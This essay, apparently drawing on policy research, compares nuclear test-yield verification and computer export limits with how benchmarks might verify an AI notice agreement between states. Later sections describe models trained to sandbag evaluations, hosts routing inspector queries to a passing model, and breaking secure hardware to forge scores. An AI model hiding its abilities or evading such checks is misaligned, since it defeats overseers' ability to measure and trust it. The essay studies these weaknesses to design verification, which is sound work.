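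### Accusations of cheating

When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring service reported Soviet tests far above it. The service's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting for geology. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. By the published formulas, the full correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40 magnitude units, and applying half of it would make a legal test look like one of 265 kilotons. (The government kept its own constants secret, so its figures would have differed.)

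From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charges on a failure to account for the differences between the sites. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that the Soviets were cheating and that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting them. The Alaskan result counts against that explanation for the correction, because it came 12 years earlier.

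*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the charges. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, though the count depended on the method used. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Some results like this are inevitable, because random error will make about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons read too high. Van der Vink directed the study, so it isn't independent support for his later article. But it also cites statistical work by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

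The dispute depended on a difference of only 0.1 magnitude units. With a correction of 0.35 units, the six largest Soviet tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons. A correction of 0.25 would have raised the average to about 200 kilotons.

The treaty's original protocol offered a way to settle the matter by requiring each country to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. The US Senate delayed ratification partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two countries didn't exchange the data until June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect.

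### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so its estimate for a 150-kiloton test would usually fall between 115 and 195 kilotons. But an error of one metre in measuring the distance to the explosion could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

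In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists monitor an explosion at its own test site. CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite. A yield in that range would have violated the treaty. Soviet seismic stations measured the same explosion at 140 kilotons. Neither government believed that the United States had broken the treaty, and the CORRTEX result didn't show that it had, because a reading of 160 kilotons is compatible with a yield as low as 123.

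The experiment was more useful for calibration. If both sides know the yield of one explosion at a site, they can adjust the seismic formula for that site instead of using constants from Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibration to reduce the error of the best seismic methods from a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 to 1.3, matching the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. Once a site was calibrated, foreign teams would not have to attend every test.

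In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two countries also negotiated a new protocol, which, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, combined on-site measurement with seismic monitoring of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the protocol was never used to measure a Soviet test.

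### Limits that ordinary computers overtook

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia because of their military uses. It rated the computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula combined the theoretical speeds of a machine's processors and adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, pointed out that this rating didn't show how fast a machine would run a particular program.

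The limit for China and Russia was 7,000 MTOPS until August 1999, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised it. It was 28,000 by August 2000, according to GAO. In January 2002, the President announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000. The limit grew 27-fold in 29 months, doubling about every six months.

The U.S. government was trying to keep its export restrictions in line with what anyone could buy. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that the Bush administration expected machines with 32 ordinary Intel processors to become widely available in early 2002. The administration also argued that countries could link small computers into something as powerful as a supercomputer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that the official justification focused on whether such computers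 were available. Limiting machines that are for sale everywhere does little good, but their availability does not show what a foreign weapons programme could do with them.

The measure itself was also failing. Computer makers complained that it no longer reflected the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) concedes that composite theoretical performance was hard to calculate and ranked computers poorly. Its replacement, adjusted peak performance, was simpler:

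APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + …

*R* is a processor's peak speed in trillions of calculations a second on 64-bit numbers. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The new limit of 0.75 therefore allowed 2.5 trillion calculations a second on non-vector processors but 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

### A chip designed for the limit

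American controls on AI chips now apply to individual chips. Since October 2023 they have used total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H20 can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 296 trillion on 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 2,368 either way.

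The 2023 rules restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also restricted chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after these rules appeared, and its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold.

Nvidia's H20 chip has only about 15% of the total processing performance (TPP) of its H100, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much more useful for that work than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government required an export licence for the H20 despite its low TPP, citing its memory and connection speeds, but in July the government agreed to grant licences.

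Nvidia had done something similar under the 2022 rules, which covered only chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia sold China a version of its A100 with the same arithmetic speed but connections limited to 400 gigabytes a second. The 2023 rules dropped the connection test. A company that knows the formula can comply with the rules by reducing only what the formula counts.

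### Five conditions for a workable limit

The two cases suggest that a measured limit needs a stable physical quantity, joint calibration, a known measurement error, a way to revise the limit, and access.

Nuclear yield is a stable quantity. Both countries define a kiloton as a trillion calories, with perhaps slight differences in which energy they count, so 150 kilotons meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. Computer speed is also a physical quantity, but combining different kinds of processor into one number requires weights, which new designs can make obsolete. A limit with a stable unit can still lose relevance. Van der Vink and Paine note that large tests became less important as missiles grew more accurate.

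Countries have to calibrate jointly because one that supplies its own reference data could falsify them. The original treaty protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported. On-site measurements in 1988 made this possible. Export controls don't need the buyer's agreement, but exporting countries have to calculate performance in the same way, or a machine that one of them restricts may be legal to buy from another. The United States adopted adjusted peak performance after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on it in December 2005.

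Officials need to know a measurement's likely error and interpret it correctly. In the 1970s, American seismic estimates were supposed to be accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 could therefore be as large as 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test would read 150 or less only about once in 40 times. A 200-kiloton test would have about a one-in-five chance of reading below 150, and the chance of three such tests in a row all doing so would be less than 1%. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency went further, citing uncertainty about Soviet compliance as a reason to call violations likely.

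Averaging ten independent estimates would have cut the uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.25. It wouldn't have removed a wrong geological correction that all ten shared, so calibration mattered more than extra readings. Designers also couldn't predict a weapon's yield exactly, so a provision of the treaty known as the "whoops" clause allowed each country to slightly exceed the limit by accident once or twice a year.

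The computer limits showed why a rule needs a procedure for revision. Exporters had to notify the government of sales above a certain performance level, and under *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56* the President could change that level 60 days after sending Congress a justification. The procedure worked quickly enough, but GAO found that presidential reports had not considered all the military uses of the newly permitted machines, although the law required it. A revision can also make a rule stricter. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a new test ban could start with a limit of 10 kilotons, with the limit falling as monitors gained experience. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones.

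Access includes the right to place instruments and to know where they are needed. The treaty confined weapons tests to designated sites, and CORRTEX required inspectors at the site before the explosion, so it was useless against a secret test elsewhere. Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could help both to measure tests at the designated sites and to detect secret ones elsewhere. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up three stations around the Kazakh test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The next year, the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 official stations, while complaining that seismologists lacked data from the area.

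Export officials need to know where computers go and who uses them. When the United States relaxed its limits in 1996, it made exporters responsible for checking their customers, and the number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters were also supposed to report on how customers used the machines, but GAO found the information incomplete.

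## Whether benchmarks can verify an agreement on AI

Two rival states might agree to give each other 30 days' notice before deploying a model that scores above a set level on an agreed cyber suite. This demands less than the rule in Baker's example, under which training must stop at a set score, because it bans nothing. It still needs verification, because a state that kept quiet about a strong hacking model would gain time before its rival began repairing its networks. In this example, the host is the state whose developer built the model, and the inspector is the other state.

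A state's notice that it is about to deploy a dangerous model needs little checking, since a state has few reasons to announce a model it doesn't have, apart from wanting to look strong. A state that gives no notice is in effect claiming that nothing it is about to deploy exceeds the agreed threshold. That claim is harder to check, and most verification work goes into testing it.

### Agreeing on the line

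The two states first have to choose the score at which notice is due. Suppose they want notice of any model that can solve 60% of the tasks, and each test uses 400 tasks drawn at random from a larger hidden pool. With one attempt at each task, the standard error at 60% is about 2.4 points. If notice were due only at a measured score of 60% or higher, a model with a true success rate of exactly 60% would go unreported about half the time.

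To catch 95% of such models, the states would have to set the line at 56%. A model with a true rate of 52% would then trigger an unnecessary notice about once in 18 tests, which is acceptable if a notice does little harm. If crossing the line required a company to stop selling its model, the host would want the margin added rather than subtracted, putting the line at about 64%.

The agreement also has to specify which test counts. If the host could take five tests with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, the chance that a model with a true score of 60% would score below the threshold would rise from 5% to 23%. Registering every test in advance would prevent this.

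The choice of harness probably causes more error than chance does, since changing the harness moved one American model's score by 37 points. The states could test each model in both the host's best harness and one the inspector supplies, and count the higher score. They could practise on an open-weight model both already have, much as the nuclear powers calibrated their instruments on a shared explosion.

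A precise threshold may still be set at the wrong level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, treats where to set the threshold as a separate and unsolved problem. An inspector may be able to prove that a model scores below a threshold without knowing whether that threshold is low enough to keep people safe.

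### Finding every model that counts

An inspector can test only the models it knows about. Baker, who is also the lead author of the RAND paper, and his colleagues break verification into four claims that an inspector has to check:

- The host really did the training and other computing work that it declared.
- The declared models have the properties that the rules require.
- The host's known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
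- The host has no hidden data centres large enough to matter.

Benchmarks can help verify only one of these, the properties of declared models. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors would detect 95% of false scores but only 20% of hidden models, the state will hide a model, and better benchmarks won't improve the odds of detecting it. Early nuclear safeguards had the same weakness. Baker recounts that inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

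The main proposed remedy for known data centres is compute accounting, in which the operator shows that declared work used nearly all the available chip time. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the inspector can confirm 20 million chip-hours of declared work, 1.6 million remain, enough to run about 740 chips for the full 90 days. Baker and colleagues design their methods to catch work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so a secret training run of that size would need more chip time than remains.

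Baker and colleagues acknowledge that most of their methods may not detect small-scale work, which might easily include further training of an existing model on hacking tasks. This matters for a cyber agreement because developers can raise a model's hacking ability this way, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

The accounts can also mislead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations in theory may actually use 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who doesn't know how much calculation a developer repeats can't tell ordinary repetition from a hidden job.

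*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for hidden data centres with satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It also describes a way to evade each method. A state can put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, or build it inside a power plant so that its electricity use doesn't stand out. It can avoid customs records by making its own chips. Using several methods together makes hiding harder, because a site that satellites miss still needs chips and staff.

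The agreement must define deployment too. Testing the other side's public products would miss a model that only its intelligence service uses. If the agreement required notice only before a public release, a company could use a model in-house for months without telling anyone.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Once a model is on the list, the inspector needs to know that the host tested that model and not a weaker one. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one weight produces a different string, and nobody can recover the weights from the string. The host can give the inspector the hash before the test without revealing anything useful about the model. If the deployed model later has the same hash, its weights are identical to the tested ones.

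The hash has to come from the computer that is serving users, or the host could send the old hash again. Secure hardware can report it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, considered the problem solved in principle and estimated that a working system was one to four years away. The hash should also cover the code that runs the model, since the same weights can score very differently with different tools.

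A hash can only show that two models are identical. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so an honest host would fail the check after a minor update. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution: a system that produces signed records of operations such as further training or compressing the weights to lower precision, along with hashes of the model before and after. The host could then show that the deployed model is a compressed version of the tested one.

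The states would still have to decide how much further training requires a new test. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how far a model may change before wide release. But even a small change can be harmful. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct example restored abilities that models had been hiding. For a cyber agreement, requiring a new test after any further training would be safer, though developers who update their models every few weeks would resist it.

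If no secure hardware is available, the inspector can test the deployed model through its public service and compare scores. With 400 tasks in each test, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the inspector could distinguish only a difference of about seven points or more from chance. The host might also recognise the inspector's questions from their content or the network address they come from, and send them to the model that passed.

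### Keeping both sides' secrets

The host won't share its model's weights, and the inspector won't share the benchmark tasks because the host could train on them. The best-developed way to protect both is a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The processor signs a record of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.

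In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a benchmark test on this principle. Anyone can inspect the basic software in advance. The developer then sends encrypted weights, and the auditor sends encrypted tasks and marking code. Only the protected environment can decrypt them. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the tasks and the code. When the developer later runs the model in the same kind of environment, users can get a signed statement that their answer came from the tested model.

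The researchers' prototype was far too slow for a suite of cyber benchmarks. It ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.84 tokens a second on ordinary processors, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, a hacking attempt that wrote 300,000 tokens would take almost two days instead of 25 minutes. The researchers also had to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version, run with a different context size, scored 58.9%. If the host tested a compressed model and deployed the full one, the treaty score would understate the deployed model's ability.

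Newer hardware has largely removed the speed problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that their system adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations on Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion weights on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. With good settings, protection reduced speed by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight, though unsuitable settings can raise the loss to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in low figures, and they did not test security.

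Security against a hostile state is much less certain. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, whereas the next generation encrypts both. The host also owns the building and can open the machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their analysis, and Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia didn't design its protection to withstand advanced ones. Researchers have extracted signing keys from server processors by attaching cheap equipment to the memory, and have then run GPU work outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's checks. A host that did the same could read the inspector's tasks and sign any score it liked.

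The manufacturer is another weak point. Chinese officials might suspect that Washington could obtain Nvidia's keys, and American officials would have the same worry about Huawei, which has built or plans to build its own version of the technology. The states could run the test on both companies' hardware and compare the results. Schnabl and colleagues observe that this makes the score more trustworthy but the weights and tasks less secure, since breaking either system would expose them.

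A neutral facility would depend less on the chips. Both states would guard a small data centre, the host would bring its model and the inspector its tasks, and only the score would leave. This would also allow deeper testing, such as training the model further. The main drawbacks are that the host must take its most valuable file into a building its rival helps guard, and that the inspector still needs evidence that the host brought the right model.

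A secure test can release very little information. A score from 0 to 400 carries at most nine bits, while the weights of a 229-billion-parameter model take up more than 900 billion bits even when compressed. But an inspector who sees only the score can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, refused the tasks or had a broken tool. Full records of the attempts would show this, but they would also reveal the reasoning of the host's model to the inspector. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both states could build an AI system to examine the sensitive material and report only a conclusion. They estimate that such systems are one to four years away, and both states would also have to trust the system they built.

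Cryptographic proofs do not rely on any chip or building. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host produces an answer and a mathematical proof that the committed weights generated it, and the inspector checks the proof without learning the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) combined such proofs to certify benchmark scores for models up to medium-sized transformers, the type of network used in language models.

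The obstacle is the amount of computation that cryptographic proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and cites a system that needed about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. If one such proof could cover a whole step of an agent's work, a suite with 400 tasks and 100 steps per task would need 40,000 proofs, which would take one machine about 14 months.

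*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. The paper projects that proving GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, would take about 14 minutes of GPU time if a single GPU proved the layers one after another. The widest complete layer measured was only a sixth of that model's width. The method hides only the weights. The host has to see the tasks to run them, so the inspector would need 400 new hacking tasks for every test.

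Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster check, in which proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The host commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The inspector picks one value in the output and checks that it follows from the values that fed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check, working back to the input. However, the check reveals parts of the model, and its security argument covers only cases where the host used a model that behaves substantially differently, so a lightly retrained version might pass.

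| Method | Hides the weights? | Hides the tasks? | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the chip is secure | Yes, if the chip is secure | Fast on new chips, unproven against states | Physical attacks, trust in the manufacturer |
| Neutral facility | Yes, if both sides guard it well | Yes, if both sides guard it well | Proposal | Proving that the host brought the right model |
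| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Small models | Cost |
| Random checks of the calculation | Partly | No | Tested on a model with 7 billion weights | May miss small changes to the model |

Secure hardware is the only one of these methods that looks close to practical use. Baker and colleagues report that UK AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. But those partners had chosen to work together, and none had a reason to attack the chip. For two rival states, secure hardware inside a neutral facility would be more convincing than either the hardware or the facility alone, because the facility's guards would prevent physical attacks.

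### Confirming the result and acting in time

The inspector can confirm a score by repeating part of the test. If the host had falsified the results of 40 of the 400 tasks, rerunning 30 at random would expose at least one false result about 96% of the time. Both runs have to make the same random choices. Otherwise, the model could pass a task in one run and fail it in the other even if the host falsified nothing. The inspector also needs a second protected place to rerun the tasks.

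Anchuri and colleagues describe how a referee can find out which of two computers is right if they still disagree, provided that one of them calculates and reports correctly. The referee compares their results halfway through the calculation. If these match, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. Repeating the process would narrow a billion steps to one in about 30 rounds, and the referee could then check that step directly.

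All of this proves that a particular model produced a particular score, but an authentic low score can still come from a model trained to fail. The inspector would therefore need the right to retrain the model during the test. Scher and Thiergart say that secure hardware might allow this, but the two sides would have trouble specifying which programs the inspector could run. They also warn that it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out an advanced model's full ability.

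Disputes could use up the 30 days. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of data centres, and partial penalties. If each of the first three took ten days, the host could deploy its model before the inspector could ask for a pause.

The agreement could pause the deadline while a dispute is open. A pause matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, but it would also let an inspector delay a rival's product by raising doubts. Limiting the number or length of disputes would reduce the temptation to do so.

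*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is stricter. If existing methods can't provide enough assurance that AI chips are not doing prohibited work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. This gives a state that wants to use its chips a strong incentive to make verification work. Such a rule would be disproportionate in an agreement that only requires notice, but a ban on deployment until the host completes the agreed test would follow the same principle.

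### Benchmarks and compute limits

Scher and Thiergart call evaluations a more direct measure of AI progress than limits on computation. They suggest that countries could reduce the pressure to race by testing each other's models, since each would be more confident that the other was keeping to an agreement to go slowly. But they think the science of evaluation still needs much development. Two of the three goals they examine concern chips and training runs.

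Other proposals rely even more on hardware. All ten methods in Wasil and colleagues' survey aim to find unauthorised training runs or data centres. Baker built his 2023 proposal around mechanisms in the chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three of them monitor chips, using built-in security features, taps on the network connecting the chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. This scheme uses evaluations to check models that the other methods have identified.

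| | Benchmark threshold | Limit on training computation |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | A tested ability in a model the inspector can reach | A large training run, whatever ability results |
| Earliest warning | When a partly trained model is ready to test | Before or during training |
| Cheap ways around it | Train the model to score low, or leave it off the list | Distil a rival's model, or train an existing one further |
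| Expensive ways around it | Break the secure hardware | Hide thousands of chips |
| How it ages | Tasks leak, and better tools raise scores | The same ability takes less computation |

Benchmarks and compute limits differ most in how hard they are to cheat on. A state can teach a model to fail certain tasks with a little extra training, but to hide a frontier training run it has to hide a large industrial operation. Spreading the run over many smaller sites makes it easier to hide, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make monitoring harder. Still, cheating on a compute limit will probably take many more accomplices than cheating on a test.

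Compute limits become outdated quickly as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the states set a limit at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today. By the estimates Barnett cites, developers could build that model within the limit after about two years at the slowest and less than seven months at the fastest. The states would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary work under inspection.

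A benchmark threshold doesn't have this problem, because a model that can carry out an attack counts however little computation went into it. Saturation also matters less than it does for measuring a national lead, since the test has to be accurate only near the threshold. But once most new models score above the threshold, most releases trigger a notice, and the notices carry little information. Baker and colleagues doubt that states can hold back any fixed level of capability or computation indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new abilities and use them for defence before those abilities spread.

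The two measures work better together. The amount of computation could determine which models the host must test, and the score could determine which of those require notice. Baker and colleagues suggest evaluations at regular intervals of training computation, so a developer might have to test a model ten times during a long run. The inspector would then get a warning before the model was finished, and faking a single test would help the host less.

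### How much proof each use needs

An agreement that leads only to a meeting can rest on weaker evidence than one that leads to penalties. If an unnecessary response costs *F* and a missed violation costs *M*, responding makes sense when the probability of a violation is greater than:

*F*/(*F* + *M*)

The table uses invented costs and sets the cost of a missed violation at 100.

| Response to a suspicious result | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Respond above |
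|---|---|---|
| Ask for a consultation | 5 | 5% |
| Require a delay and stronger security | 50 | 33% |
| Impose penalties for a violation | 400 | 80% |

Confidence-building needs the least proof because no response depends on the result. The two states could start by exchanging scores they measured themselves. Scher and Thiergart rate this as feasible within a year but say it provides very little confidence by itself. The exchange would still show each side how the other runs its tests, and a state would lose credibility if its published scores later turned out to be false.

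An inspector needs only a reasonable suspicion to request a consultation. An unexpectedly high benchmark score from the rival's public service, an intelligence report or an unexplained cluster of chips would be enough. The inspector could use its own secret tasks, since it wouldn't have to prove anything to the host, and could raise the matter through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have already announced.

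When a score triggers an obligation, the host has something to lose and will question the measurement. Both states then need an agreed threshold, registered tests and evidence that the tested model is the deployed one. This seems achievable within a few years for a model the host has declared, if both states accept a jointly guarded facility. The notice agreement is of this kind, and its obligation is mild enough that an occasional false alarm would do little damage.

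To prove compliance, the host has to convince the inspector that no undeclared model crosses the line. It may have to bring the inspector's estimate of the probability that such a model exists below 5%, the level at which the inspector would ask for talks. Low scores on declared models reveal little about undeclared ones, so most of the evidence has to come from chip accounting, inspections and people's testimony. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably get around chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.
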